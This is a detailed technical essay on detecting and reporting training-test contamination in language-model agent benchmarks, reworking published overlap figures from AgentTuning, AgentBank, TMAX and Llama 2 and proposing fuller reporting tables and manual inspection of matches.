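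Some benchmarks consist mostly of examples too short to match at all. *Latxa* (2024), which describes an open language model for Basque, includes a language test whose median question is four words long. Its developers searched for the longest matching run in each test item, from the item's full length down to one word, instead of using a fixed run length. They reported contamination at several lengths, and for each length they counted only the items long enough to contain a run of that length, so very short items did not make the benchmark look cleaner. This gives readers more information than a single percentage, but it does not label examples as clean or dirty.

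*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search tool called decon that adjusts for length. It gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and lowers the scores of short items unless the match is perfect. An earlier step in the search is meant to be strictest with texts of up to 20 tokens and to relax gradually until 50. The formula printed for that step seems to be reversed, since it reduces the overlap of long texts, which makes them harder to flag. Being stricter with short texts is still sensible, because a ten-word match is weaker evidence than a fifty-word one even if both cover the whole example.

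### What a wrong label costs

When a developer is removing training data, a false alarm usually deletes one clean document, while a miss leaves a test item in the data. This favours a low cut-off, as long as it does not delete too much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on another family of open models, used a modified version of decon and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. When the figures were compiled, the logs contained 197,149 matches in 88,625 removed documents, and about 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched.

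*K2-Horizon* could probably have set a lower cut-off without much harm. For a test item with an answer but no background passage, decon normally weights the question at 75% and the answer at 25%. If *K2-Horizon* kept those weights, a document containing the full text of a long question but not its answer would score 0.75 and stay in the training data. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for cybersecurity work, uses a lower threshold. It flags a test sample if more than 50% of its tokens align with a piece of training text, as a compromise between catching real overlaps and ignoring incidental ones.

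False alarms do more harm in agent training because the datasets are small. Many of AgentInstruct's 336 ALFWorld trajectories have similarly worded instructions, so a low cut-off could remove much of the useful training data along with any leaks.

A developer can remove test examples instead of training data. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, dropped 162 examples from a 2024 translation test because their longest match in the source text scored above 0.7. Removing a clean example by mistake makes the test smaller and its score noisier. Each example is 2% of AgentTuning's 50-example ALFWorld test.

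When the aim is to report a score, both errors matter, because false alarms dilute the dirty group with clean examples and missed leaks can inflate the clean group's score. Llama 2's two cut-offs suit this purpose, as long as the developer also reports how many examples fall between them.

An accusation that a model's score depends on leaked tests needs the strongest evidence, because a false one can damage an innocent developer's reputation. An overlap score over 80% is only a reason to look further. The accuser should read the matching text and check whether it includes the answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the matching text for nearly a third of the dirty examples did not. Overlooking a leak does less harm, since someone can still raise it when better evidence appears.

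### Scoring short agent instructions

Before choosing n, a developer should count the tokens in every instruction. Any instruction with fewer than n tokens should have a label such as "too short to check", because calling it clean would imply that the search could have found a leak. The developer can still search for the whole instruction as a single string, but then has to read the results to rule out false positives. One false positive in *Infini-gram mini* was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in a list of unrelated sentences.

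A run length of eight is a better starting point than 13 because it covers more of the short instructions and misses fewer leaks. It will also produce more accidental matches, but a benchmark of 50 or 200 tasks is small enough for someone to read every match.

For instructions of up to 5n tokens, the percentages are too coarse to be very informative. Publishing the length of the longest match beside the length of the instruction, for example "10 of 12 tokens", and reading the longest matches first is more informative. Weighting n-grams by rarity should also help with templates. Decon builds its index from the benchmark items, so a phrase that recurs in many test instructions should count for less than the name of an unusual object.

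The instruction, the opening observation and the reference solution should each have their own score. Otherwise, a long room description in the observation can dilute the overlap from a leaked instruction, or a familiar one can make a new instruction look dirty.

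## Reporting a rate and counts for each task

Zeng and colleagues summarize the scores and labels of each task's test examples with four numbers: a contamination rate and the counts of clean, dirty and total examples. They don't report the number of examples in the middle band, but it equals the total minus the clean and dirty counts.

| Task | Task rate | Clean | Middle band | Dirty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
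| ALFWorld | 12.00% | 34 | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Database | 4.72% | 277 | 23 | 0 | 300 |
| Knowledge Graph | 0.34% | 149 | 1 | 0 | 150 |
| Mind2Web | 3.40% | 170 | 7 | 0 | 177 |
| Operating System | 15.95% | 95 | 49 | 0 | 144 |
| WebShop | 47.18% | 3 | 196 | 1 | 200 |
| All six | 15.58% | 728 | 286 | 7 | 1,021 |

The counts for the six tasks add up to the totals in the last row. For five tasks, the number of examples also matches the test sizes that Zeng and colleagues list elsewhere, but Mind2Web has 177 examples here and 1,173 in that list. The larger figure is probably the number of steps, because the Mind2Web test scores each step of an example as a separate problem. Dividing 1,173 by 177 gives 6.6 steps per example, close to the average of 7 turns in the same list.

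The middle band matters most for WebShop, where it holds 98% of the examples. A reader who sees only "3 clean, 1 dirty" next to a total of 200 could easily miss this. WebShop also accounts for 196 of the 286 middle-band examples in the last row, so the combined figures describe the other five tasks poorly.

### Bounding the average rate from the counts

The counts limit what the average example rate can be, because the 20% and 80% cut-offs set a range for each label. The average is lowest if every example sits at the bottom of its range and highest if every example sits at the top. For a task with c clean, m middle-band and d dirty examples out of N, the mean example rate therefore lies between

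(0.2m + 0.8d) / N and (0.2c + 0.8m + d) / N.

For ALFWorld, the lower limit is (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6) / 50, or 13.6%. The table compares these limits with the rates Zeng and colleagues report.

| Task | Lowest possible mean | Reported task rate | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 13.6% | 12.00% | 41.6% |
| Database | 1.5% | 4.72% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge Graph | 0.1% | 0.34% | 20.4% |
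| Mind2Web | 0.8% | 3.40% | 22.4% |
| Operating System | 6.8% | 15.95% | 40.4% |
| WebShop | 20.0% | 47.18% | 79.2% |
| All six | 6.2% | 15.58% | 37.4% |

ALFWorld's reported rate is below the lowest mean its counts allow, so it can't be the plain average of the example rates. The other rates could all be plain averages, but the ranges of possible means are too wide to confirm this. WebShop's counts allow a mean anywhere from 20% to 79%, which is a good reason to publish a rate as well as the counts.

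### Averaging over examples or over tokens

A developer can also calculate a task rate by pooling, which means dividing the total number of contaminated tokens in all the examples by the total number of tokens. Unlike a plain average, pooling gives longer examples more weight. Here is an invented task with five test examples, searched for exact runs of ten tokens.

| Example | Tokens | Contaminated tokens | Example rate | Label |
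|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 100% | Dirty |
| B | 20 | 10 | 50% | Middle band |
| C | 30 | 0 | 0% | Clean |
| D | 60 | 10 | 17% | Clean |
| E | 80 | 0 | 0% | Clean |

The mean example rate is 33%. The pooled rate is lower, at 15% (30 contaminated tokens out of 200), because the two longest examples contain most of the text but little of the overlap.

Pooling could explain ALFWorld's 12.00% if its dirty examples are shorter than its clean ones. The length of the examples gives a rough test. ALFWorld has 16 examples that are not clean, and each must contain at least one matching run of ten tokens, so there are at least 160 contaminated tokens. If contaminated tokens are 12% of the total, the 50 examples have at least 1,333 tokens, or about 27 each. This seems too long for instructions such as "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine", which has eight words.

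The minimum is lower if Zeng and colleagues did not count the mismatched tokens inside a run as contaminated. Each matching run would then contribute at least six contaminated tokens instead of ten, and an average length of 16 tokens would be enough. So pooling is possible only if they left out the mismatched tokens or compared more text than the instruction alone.

The other possibility is that someone entered the wrong percentage for ALFWorld. Six of its 50 examples are dirty, which is exactly the reported 12.00%. A pooled rate would match the dirty share to two decimal places only by coincidence. The dirty share can't be the general formula, because it is far from the reported rate in every other row. Zeng and colleagues do not say how they calculated any of the rates.

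The combined rate of 15.58% is also hard to reproduce. Weighting each task rate by its number of examples gives 14.1%, and a simple average of the six task rates gives 13.9%. A wrong entry for ALFWorld would not explain the difference, because its rate would have to be about 42.1% for the weighted average to reach 15.58%, and its highest possible mean is 41.6%. Pooling over tokens is the more likely explanation, because it would give WebShop extra weight if its examples were longer than average.

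Even a correctly calculated combined rate depends on arbitrary facts about the benchmark, such as what counts as one example. If Mind2Web were counted as 1,173 steps instead of 177 tasks and kept its rate of 3.40%, the example-weighted average would fall from 14.1% to 8.8%, with no change in the training data or the test. Developers should report the tasks separately and treat the combined rate as optional.

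### The share of test examples with any match

*AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a different percentage, the share of each test's examples that have at least one 9-gram, or at least one 13-gram, in common with the training data. Song, Xiong and colleagues collected 51,287 trajectories covering 16 tasks and fine-tuned several open models on them, together with general conversations from ShareGPT and programming data from Evol-CodeAlpaca. The table gives the results for the AgentBank trajectories.

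| Test | Examples | Any 9-gram match | Any 13-gram match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 100 | 1% | 0% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 100 | 20% | 12% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 100 | 3% | 0% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 100 | 15% | 4% |
| IC-SQL (database queries) | 100 | 7% | 0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 100 | 12% | 1% |
| Mind2Web | 1,173 | 8% | 3% |
| WebShop | 200 | 41% | 14% |
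| ALFWorld | 134 | 14% | 8% |
| Five held-out tasks | 100 to 460 each | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the match length from 9 to 13 reduces the number of matching WebShop examples from 82 to 28. Reporting both lengths is useful because it shows how much of the overlap consists of short runs. But like GPT-3's any-match rule, it does not show how much of each example matched.

Song and colleagues also searched the other two training sets separately. ShareGPT matched only MBPP, with 7% of examples matching for runs of 9 and 3% for runs of 13. Evol-CodeAlpaca matched 18% of MBPP examples for runs of 9 and 4% for runs of 13. For runs of 9, it also matched 2% of MATH, 1% of IC-SQL and 2% of MiniWoB++, a held-out test of computer tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that the held-out tasks have no contamination problem, but about nine of the 460 MiniWoB++ examples had some overlap with the code data, and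 someone should at least have read those examples.

Separate figures for each training set help to locate a problem, but adding them up can count the same example more than once. The three training sets matched 12%, 7% and 18% of the MBPP examples at the shorter length. The share of examples with a match in at least one set could be anywhere from 18%, if the matches overlap completely, to 37%, if they don't overlap at all. A report should also give one figure for all the training data together.

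Rounding can also hide a few matches. Song and colleagues round to whole percentages, so two matches among MiniWoB++'s 460 examples would appear as 0%, while a count would show them. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system of agents that write simulated environments as code, gives only counts. Its developers checked whether web pages retrieved by one agent shared any run of ten tokens with the reference code, and found no matches in 32 examples from one benchmark and 18 from another. With 18 examples, a single match would change the rate by 5.6 percentage points, so "0 of 18" is more informative than "0%".

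### The share of training tasks that match a benchmark

A developer can also report overlap as a percentage of training tasks instead of test examples, as Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) do in *TMAX*. They built a training set of 13,565 command-line tasks and compared the task descriptions with those in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the related TB-Lite. They flagged a training task if any run of 13 tokens in its description also occurred in a benchmark description.

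They applied the same check to datasets from other developers. The last column below shows how many flagged tasks each dataset could contain with a rate that still rounds to 0.0%.

| Training set | Training tasks | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Most flagged tasks that round to 0.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-13K | 13,565 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6 |
| Endless Terminals | About 2,400 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
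| TermiGen | About 3,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| TerminalTraj | About 5,500 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
| CLI-Gym | About 1,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| SWE-Smith | About 59,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29 |

OpenThinker-Agent, another dataset in the comparison, also had 0.0% on both benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues report no overlap for TMAX-13K, so its zeros are probably exact.

The highest figure, 0.5% for TerminalTraj, represents about 28 training tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 test tasks. The overlap would affect 1.1% of the benchmark if all 28 matched the same test task, and 31% if each matched a different one. The 0.5% rate would be the same in both cases. Adding unrelated training tasks would also lower the rate without removing any matches.

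The share of training tasks that match test tasks helps a developer decide how much data to remove, but the number of affected test tasks is more relevant for judging a benchmark score. A developer can get both from one search by recording which training task matched which test task.

The benchmark version also matters. Ivison and colleagues ran most of their evaluations on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but checked only version 2.0. Their reason was that 2.1 is a modified version of 2.0. This is reasonable for unchanged tasks, but it leaves any rewritten descriptions unchecked, and these would be easy to search.

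### Why the percentages are not comparable

A developer could call any of these measures the contamination rate, but they differ widely for the invented task with five examples. Its mean example rate is 33% and its pooled rate is 15%. Three of the five examples (60%) have a match, and one (20%) is dirty. If the matching text came from four tasks in a training set of 1,000, the share of training tasks with a match would be 0.4%.

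Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public web page that tracks overlap between benchmarks and large text collections. It defines the contamination rate as the percentage of dirty entries. Readers can use AgentTuning's counts to recalculate its results under this definition and, approximately, under AgentBank's.

| Measure | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Task rate reported by Zeng and colleagues | 47.18% | 12.00% |
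| Share of dirty examples, from the same counts | 0.5% | 12% |
| Share with any match, from the same counts | At least 98.5% | At least 32% |
| Share with any 9-gram match, reported by Song and colleagues | 41% | 14% |

The first and last rows look similar but measure different things, so they don't show that the two training sets overlap with the tests by about the same amount. On the same measure, at least 98.5% of WebShop's test examples match AgentTuning's data and only 41% match AgentBank's. AgentBank has 5,315 WebShop trajectories and AgentTuning has 351. More training data normally produces more matches, so the difference probably comes from how the developers searched. AgentTuning's mismatch budget is the most likely cause, though the choice of text to compare may also have contributed.

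Converting the results to the same kind of percentage therefore doesn't make them comparable, because the two checks would also have to use the same match rule and test examples. Song and colleagues tested 134 ALFWorld examples, while Zeng and colleagues tested 50.

### A model report table

A useful report includes the settings, which usually apply to the whole check, and the results for each task. The table below lists the settings a reader needs, with AgentTuning's entries as an example.

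| Setting | AgentTuning's entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and split | Test sets of six AgentBench tasks; no version number |
| What counts as one example | A task, apparently including for Mind2Web, whose scores are for single steps |
| Training data searched | "Our training set"; unclear whether this includes the general conversations |
| Text compared on each side | Missing |
| Normalisation and tokenizer | Tokenized text; no further details |
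| Match rule | Runs of 10 tokens with up to 4 mismatches |
| Example score | Share of contaminated tokens |
| Cut-offs | Clean under 20%, dirty over 80% |
| Method of averaging | Missing |

The entry on training data matters because four-fifths of AgentLM's training mixture was general conversation. If Zeng and colleagues searched only the agent trajectories, the rates don't cover the rest. The match rule should also include the minimum number of times a run must occur in the training data to count. Singh and colleagues varied this minimum, along with the run length, the scoring method and the number of mismatches allowed, in tests of 7 models on 13 benchmarks.

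The results need one row per task. Here is the row for the invented task, assuming the developer read all three matching examples and found that one had leaked.

| Examples | Too short to check | Clean | Middle band | Dirty | Any match | Mean example rate | Pooled rate | Read | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 33.3% | 15.0% | 3 | 1 |

The clean, middle-band, dirty and too-short columns should add up to the number of examples, so readers can catch mistakes. The table also needs the number of matches someone read, because "0 leaked" means little if nobody looked at them. If the developer compares instructions, observations and reference solutions, each should have its own row. Singh and colleagues found support for separate rows in two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, where overlap in the answer alone better identified which examples had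 raised the score.

The table should also be close to the model's scores. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) puts the percentage of dirty examples in the same table as the scores on the full test, the clean part and the dirty part. Song and colleagues give a simpler warning in their AgentBench results by putting symbols next to the names of six of the eight tasks. Three of these tasks have test sets that may overlap with the training data, and the training data already covers the other three.

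The developer should also publish a file with one line per test example, giving its length, its number of contaminated tokens, its longest match and the training items that matched. AgentTuning's file would have had 1,021 lines. Readers could then calculate any of the percentages above, try other cut-offs and determine whether ALFWorld's 12.00% is a pooled rate or an error.

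## Why a task can have a high rate and no leaked example

Suppose two benchmarks each have 200 test examples of equal length. In the first, every example shares half of its tokens with the training data, because the examples and the training data contain the same standard sentence. In the second, four examples are full copies of training text and the other 196 have no match. The table adds an extreme version of the first benchmark.

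| Invented benchmark | Task rate | Clean | Middle band | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every example matches | 50% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Four examples match completely | 2% | 196 | 0 | 4 |
| 79% of every example matches | 79% | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The benchmark with four leaks has a rate 25 times lower than the one where only a standard sentence matches. The task rate is an average, so it rises when many examples match in part, even if none matches closely enough to be a leak. If every example falls just short of the dirty cut-off, the rate can approach 80% with no dirty examples.

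In a milder case from AgentTuning's results, Operating System has a rate of 15.95% and no dirty examples, while ALFWorld has a lower rate, 12.00%, and six dirty examples. Explaining a high rate requires finding the text that the examples share, which differs from task to task.

### Keywords and stock phrases

Zeng and colleagues say that Operating System and Database have higher rates because they involve code, so the same keywords keep appearing. But only Operating System's rate stands out. Database's 4.72% is close to Mind2Web's 3.40% and well below the rates for ALFWorld and WebShop.

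Keywords can produce long matches because code puts them in a fixed order. Take these two invented database queries, and count each word, number or symbol as one token:

- `SELECT title FROM films WHERE year = 1945 ORDER BY votes DESC LIMIT 5`
- `SELECT city FROM hotels WHERE stars = 4 ORDER BY price DESC LIMIT 5`

The queries concern different data, but nine of their 14 tokens are identical. Six of the first ten are identical, just enough for a match under AgentTuning's rule as worded. If only the identical tokens count as contaminated, the example's rate is 64%.

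This explanation works only if the test text contained code, but the instructions for these tasks are mostly in English, so stock phrases may matter more. The prompt for inventing Operating System tasks had GPT-4 state the goal with words such as "Count", "Filter out" or "How many", and name places such as "your home directory". Instructions written this way will share phrases even when the tasks differ. The Database trajectories also contain a standard sentence giving the table's name and column headers, with 13 fixed words around the name, so any test example with the same sentence could match.

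Song and colleagues found a similar cause when they read the matches for MBPP, the set of short Python programs. Most of the overlap came from package imports and common snippets such as loops. Zeng and colleagues do not report reading any Operating System or Database matches, so their explanation for those tasks is plausible but untested.

### The price clause in WebShop

To collect WebShop's instructions, Yao and colleagues showed each crowd worker a product's title, category, attributes and options, and asked for a request that an automatic shopper could follow. They told workers not to copy the whole title, and they set the price limit above the product's price. The requests therefore vary in wording, but most end with a price clause in the same form, such as "and price lower than 60.00 dollars".

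The price clause has at least 11 tokens in Llama 2's tokenizer, counting the comma before it. An instruction of T tokens that shares only this clause with the training data has an example rate of 11/T, which is 55% for 20 tokens and 37% for 30. The clause alone would put every instruction of 14 to 55 tokens in the middle band.

This fits AgentTuning's WebShop results well. An average length of about 23 tokens would produce the reported rate of 47.18%, and that length is plausible for instructions that average 15.9 words. It would also explain why 196 of the 200 examples are in the middle band. The three clean examples may be among the few WebShop instructions that lack a price clause.

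The template explanation fits the results but does not rule out leaks. A reworded leaked instruction could keep its price clause and fall in the middle band with the others. A developer could test the explanation by deleting the clause from both the training and test data and repeating the search. If templates caused the overlap, the rate should fall close to zero.

### One instruction with several unrelated matches

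Zeng and colleagues illustrate the WebShop overlap with a request for "a queen size bedspread set in the color redwood" at under 60 dollars. They report that it matches two training instructions, one for a slim-fit T-shirt in "the color blue2" with the same price clause and one for a queen-size platform bed.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "i'm" into three tokens, "redwood" and "blue2" into two each, and the price into five, and keeps every other word as one token. The test instruction then has 26 tokens.

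| Part of the test instruction | Tokens | Training instruction that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| i'm looking for | 5 | Neither |
| a queen size | 3 | Platform bed |
| bedspread set in | 3 | Neither |
| the color | 2 | T-shirt |
| redwood | 2 | Neither |
| , and price lower than 60.00 dollars | 11 | T-shirt |

The example rate depends on which of these parts count. The next table compares the share of tokens in all matches with the share in the longest match. Its last row adds another training instruction that opens with "i'm looking for a" but asks for a different product. The 351 WebShop trajectories very probably include such an instruction, because the opening is common.

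| Matching text | Contaminated tokens | All matches | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price clause | 11 | 42% | 42% |
| Price clause and "a queen size" | 14 | 54% | 42% |
| The same, plus "the color" and "i'm looking for" | 21 | 81% | 50% |

The instruction is dirty at 81%, although no training instruction asks for a bedspread. It may be the one dirty example in WebShop, since Zeng and colleagues give it after saying that they examined the dirty examples.

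The last row counts only identical tokens. AgentTuning's definition could also mean that every token inside a matching run is contaminated, including the ones that differ. The opening would then cover the first ten tokens and the T-shirt instruction the last 17, for a rate of 100%. Many WebShop instructions have the same opening and price clause, so this looser reading would probably label far more than one of them dirty. Zeng and colleagues therefore probably counted only identical tokens. Neither reading explains the platform-bed match, because three shared tokens are too few even for the looser one.

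Singh and colleagues designed the longest-match score with such cases in mind. They give "to make every square inch of the" as an example of a stock string that can distort scores in school maths problems. For the bedspread instruction, the longest-match score lowers the rate from 81% to 50% because it doesn't add separate matches together. It still counts the price clause, which makes up most of the longest match. In short instructions, a developer has to deal with the standard wording separately.

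### Short household commands

ALFWorld's instructions come from strict templates. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes six types of household task, each with two templates that the software picks between with equal probability. A cooling task reads either "cool some {obj} and put it in {recep}" or "put a cool {obj} in {recep}", where {obj} is an object and {recep} is a receptacle.

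The table compares three possible training instructions with the test instruction "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine". Zeng and colleagues quote the heating instruction, and the other two follow the templates.

| Training instruction | Words that agree, position by position | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|
| cool some apple and put it in garbagecan | 6 of 8 | No |
| heat some mug and put it in coffeemachine | 7 of 8 | No |
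| put a cool mug in coffeemachine | 0 of 8 | Yes |

Six of the eight words in the test instruction come from the template, so any two cooling tasks that use this template share at least 75% of their words. If they also share one of the other two words, the overlap is 88%. The only training instruction with the same goal has no word in the same position as in the test instruction, and the two share at most two consecutive words. For sentences this short, overlap mostly reflects which template the software picked.

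Zeng and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's construction may explain why some test tasks differ from training tasks by only one or two words. The templates support this, and Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ALFWorld and WebShop in their own data. But an ALFWorld task also depends on the room and the positions of the objects, which the instruction does not mention.

### How to inspect the matches

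A developer can inspect a task's matches in five steps:

1. **Print the matches.** For each test example that is not clean, print the whole instruction with its matching parts marked. Beside it, print the full training instruction for each match, the trajectory it came from and the field where the match occurred.
2. **Remove the template.** List the phrases that recur across many test instructions, such as the price clause, and delete them from both sides. Keep the details that define the task, such as the product, colour and price limit in WebShop, or the verb, object and receptacle in ALFWorld.
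3. **Score the rest again.** Without its price clause, the bedspread instruction has 15 tokens, of which "a queen size" makes up 20%. Without its opening as well, it has fewer than ten tokens and cannot contain a 10-gram. At that point, it is better to compare the details one by one than to calculate another percentage.
4. **Compare the solutions.** Check whether the training trajectory would solve the test task.
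5. **Label the example.** Choose one of the four labels below. Record who made the decision and whether the solution leaked along with the instruction.

| Label | What the two texts share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | The whole task, or nearly all of it | The same product, attributes, options and price limit |
| Near-duplicate | Everything except one or two details that change the solution | Heating a mug instead of cooling it |
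| Template | Standard wording, with different details | The bedspread and the T-shirt |
| Shared vocabulary | Common words or keywords, but no standard sentence | Two database queries about different tables |

How to carry out step 4 depends on the environment. In WebShop, more than one product can earn the full reward, so a training trajectory can contain a valid answer even if the agent buys a different item from the one the crowd worker saw. The developer should run the test example's checker on the purchased product. The T-shirt trajectory fails because the agent buys the wrong type of product. In Database and Operating System, the developer can run the training solution in the test environment and check whether it passes.

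In ALFWorld, the text to compare is the opening observation, which lists the furniture in the room, and the actions. Shridhar and colleagues print a sample game in which the agent has to put a clean cloth in a bathtub basin. The agent takes a cloth from the countertop, washes it in the sink and puts it in the basin. If the cloths were somewhere else, an agent that repeated those actions would get the reply "Nothing happens" when it tried to take one from the countertop.

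### Whether one changed verb makes a leak

The mug pair is difficult to label because the texts are nearly identical but the solutions differ. Shridhar and colleagues break a heating task into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. A cooling task differs in two of these, finding the fridge and cooling the object, so a trajectory for the heating task demonstrates the other four.

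AgentTuning's success rate gives no credit for a partly completed task. ALFWorld builds on the ALFRED benchmark, whose partial-credit measure would have three conditions here: cool some object, put a mug in the coffee machine, and put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. An agent that put a hot mug in the machine would meet only the second condition and score one third.

Whether a training example leaks the solution depends more on the room than on the verb. If the training episode took place in the same room with the mug in the same place, the trajectory shows the agent where to look, and the agent only has to use the fridge instead of the microwave. In a different room, the agent still has to search, and the trajectory only gives it practice at a similar task.

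The mug pair is therefore a near-duplicate unless the rooms also match. Held-in tests naturally resemble the training tasks, but if many test examples are near-duplicates, a high score mainly shows that the agent can recombine steps it has practised. Developers should count near-duplicates and leaks separately and report both numbers.

ALFWorld also has a test set that repeats training tasks on purpose. Its 140 "seen" tasks use the same task type, object, receptacle and room as training tasks, but change the positions, number and appearance of the objects. Identical instructions are therefore normal in this set and are not evidence of a leak. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms. Song and colleagues tested 134 ALFWorld examples, the same number as in the unseen set. Zeng and colleagues do not say which set their 50 examples came from, so readers cannot tell how much similarity to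 expect.

### Whether AgentTuning's counts prove there was no leak

Zeng and colleagues reasonably say in the main text that they found no evidence of leakage. In the appendix, they go too far when they describe the absence of dirty examples in most tasks as "proving that there is no data leakage or contamination in our dataset".

A test example copied in full into the training data would have an example rate of 100% and count as dirty, unless it was too short to match. Four of the six tasks have no dirty examples, so apart from any such short examples, the training data that Zeng and colleagues searched contains no complete copies of examples from those tasks. This answers their concern that GPT-4 might write an instruction identical to one in the test set. The evidence is strongest for Knowledge Graph, where 149 of the 150 examples are clean.

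The dataset as a whole may still contain leaks. The other two tasks have seven dirty examples between them, and a leak can score below 80% if the test item was rewritten or the compared text includes a long passage that did not leak. Singh and colleagues describe a possible case at a much lower score. A school maths question asks about wheels for 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest training text contains "cars and 73 motorcycles" after a different number of cars. The question scores only 0.115, which would make it clean under a 20% cut-off. Singh and colleagues still think the match is unlikely to be a false positive, partly because the two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. One question is weak evidence, but such an unusual phrase deserves a closer look than a price clause of the same length.

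Because only one WebShop example is dirty, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the method of generating tasks caused the overlap. The bedspread example and the length of the price clause support this conclusion. However, they describe examining only the dirty examples, which leaves the 196 in the middle band unread. Comparing scores would not reliably test the conclusion, because three clean examples are too few. Singh and colleagues recommend manual inspection when a check marks almost all of a benchmark as contaminated.

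Even a random sample would help. If ten of the 196 examples had leaked, a developer who read 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of missing all ten. Finding no leaks in the sample would be good evidence that there were fewer than ten, though not that there were none. The instructions are short enough that the developer could read all 196.

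## Testing whether overlap raised the score

To find out whether overlap raised an agent's score, a developer needs the agent's result on each test example as well as the overlap counts. If overlap raised the score, the agent should do better on examples with a lot of overlap than on examples with little. Zeng and colleagues adopted Llama 2's clean and dirty labels but did not report this comparison.

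### Llama 2's four groups

*Llama 2* divides each benchmark twice, separating clean examples from "not clean" ones at the 20% cut-off and dirty examples from "not dirty" ones at the 80% cut-off. An example with a rate of 50% is both not clean and not dirty. Meta's developers expected that, if contamination had helped, clean examples would score worse than the rest and dirty examples would score better. They considered either result alone insufficient evidence.

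For each group, they calculated

Z = (X̄ − μₙ) / σₙ

where X̄ is the group's mean score and n is its number of examples. μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that random groups of n examples would get. Z is therefore the distance between the group's score and a typical random group's score, in standard deviations. A random group has a Z above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. Meta's developers counted a benchmark as affected only if Z was larger than 2 in size for all four groups.

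The 70-billion-parameter model met this condition on HellaSwag, where it scored about 82.5% overall, and on the humanities part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where it scored 65.3%.

| Group | HellaSwag examples | Score | Z | MMLU-Humanities examples | Score | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7,391 | 80.0% | −5.73 | 3,996 | 62.2% | −4.08 |
| Not clean | 2,651 | 89.5% | 9.56 | 709 | 82.7% | 9.71 |
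| Not dirty | 9,194 | 81.6% | −2.27 | 4,185 | 62.7% | −3.50 |
| Dirty | 848 | 92.2% | 7.42 | 520 | 85.8% | 9.80 |

For the dirty HellaSwag examples, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is √(0.825 × 0.175), or 38 points. Dividing by √848 gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the group's mean. The group scored 9.7 points above the benchmark average, which is about 7.4 standard errors.

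The test makes only two independent comparisons, clean against not-clean examples and dirty against not-dirty ones. Each pair makes up the whole benchmark, so if one group is below average, the other must be above it. The larger group's Z is always closer to zero, by a factor of the square root of the ratio of the group sizes. This makes the test very demanding when few examples are dirty. For the not-dirty HellaSwag group's Z to reach a magnitude of 2, the dirty group's had to reach about 6.6.

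Meta's developers also repeated the analysis with minimum match lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Requiring longer matches removes scattered fragments from unrelated documents but keeps complete copies of examples that are long enough. They reported the greatest minimum length at which each benchmark still seemed affected, which was 40 tokens for HellaSwag and 50 for MMLU-Humanities. This step is of little use for short agent instructions, because an ALFWorld instruction of about ten tokens can't contain a 20-token match.

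### Leaked questions or easier questions

Llama 2's test can't distinguish a leak from a difference in difficulty. Well-known questions appear on more web pages, and a model may answer them more accurately even if it never trained on the test. If questions with more overlap are easier, clean examples will score below average and dirty examples above it, which is the same pattern a leak would produce. Meta's developers acknowledged that the groups might not represent the whole benchmark, but checking both the clean and dirty groups doesn't solve this problem.

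Researchers have also tested HellaSwag by changing the training data. In *DataComp-LM*, most benchmarks other than HellaSwag had similar scores with and without their overlapping examples. The researchers then removed the overlapping HellaSwag material from the training set, and the model's performance did not fall. At least for that training set, the difference in HellaSwag scores probably came from something other than the overlap. This doesn't rule out an effect in Llama 2, which had different training data. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Google's Gemini team in which further training on web pages containing HellaSwag extracts did raise the score.

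The test can also miss known contamination. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* trained small GPT-2 models, some of them on data with test material deliberately added. The researchers divided the test examples into Llama 2's four groups, using higher cut-offs to get groups of similar proportions. They found no clear sign that the dirty examples scored better. In one SQuAD comparison, the dirty examples scored 10.21 and the not-dirty ones 11.37. These models were very weak, so they may not have been able to use the added test material.

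A developer can check whether clean and dirty examples differ in difficulty by running another model that did not train on the overlapping data. If that model also does better on the dirty examples, they are probably easier. For a fine-tuned agent, the same model before fine-tuning may succeed on too few tasks to show which ones are easy. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for example, succeeded on only 3 of 50 ALFWorld tasks (6%). A stronger model from another developer would be more informative, provided it had not trained on the test data either.

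### Estimated performance gain

A large Z shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but not how much the difference matters for the benchmark score. The estimated performance gain measures this in points. If a share f of the examples is flagged as contaminated, the gain is

full score − clean score = f × (flagged score − clean score).

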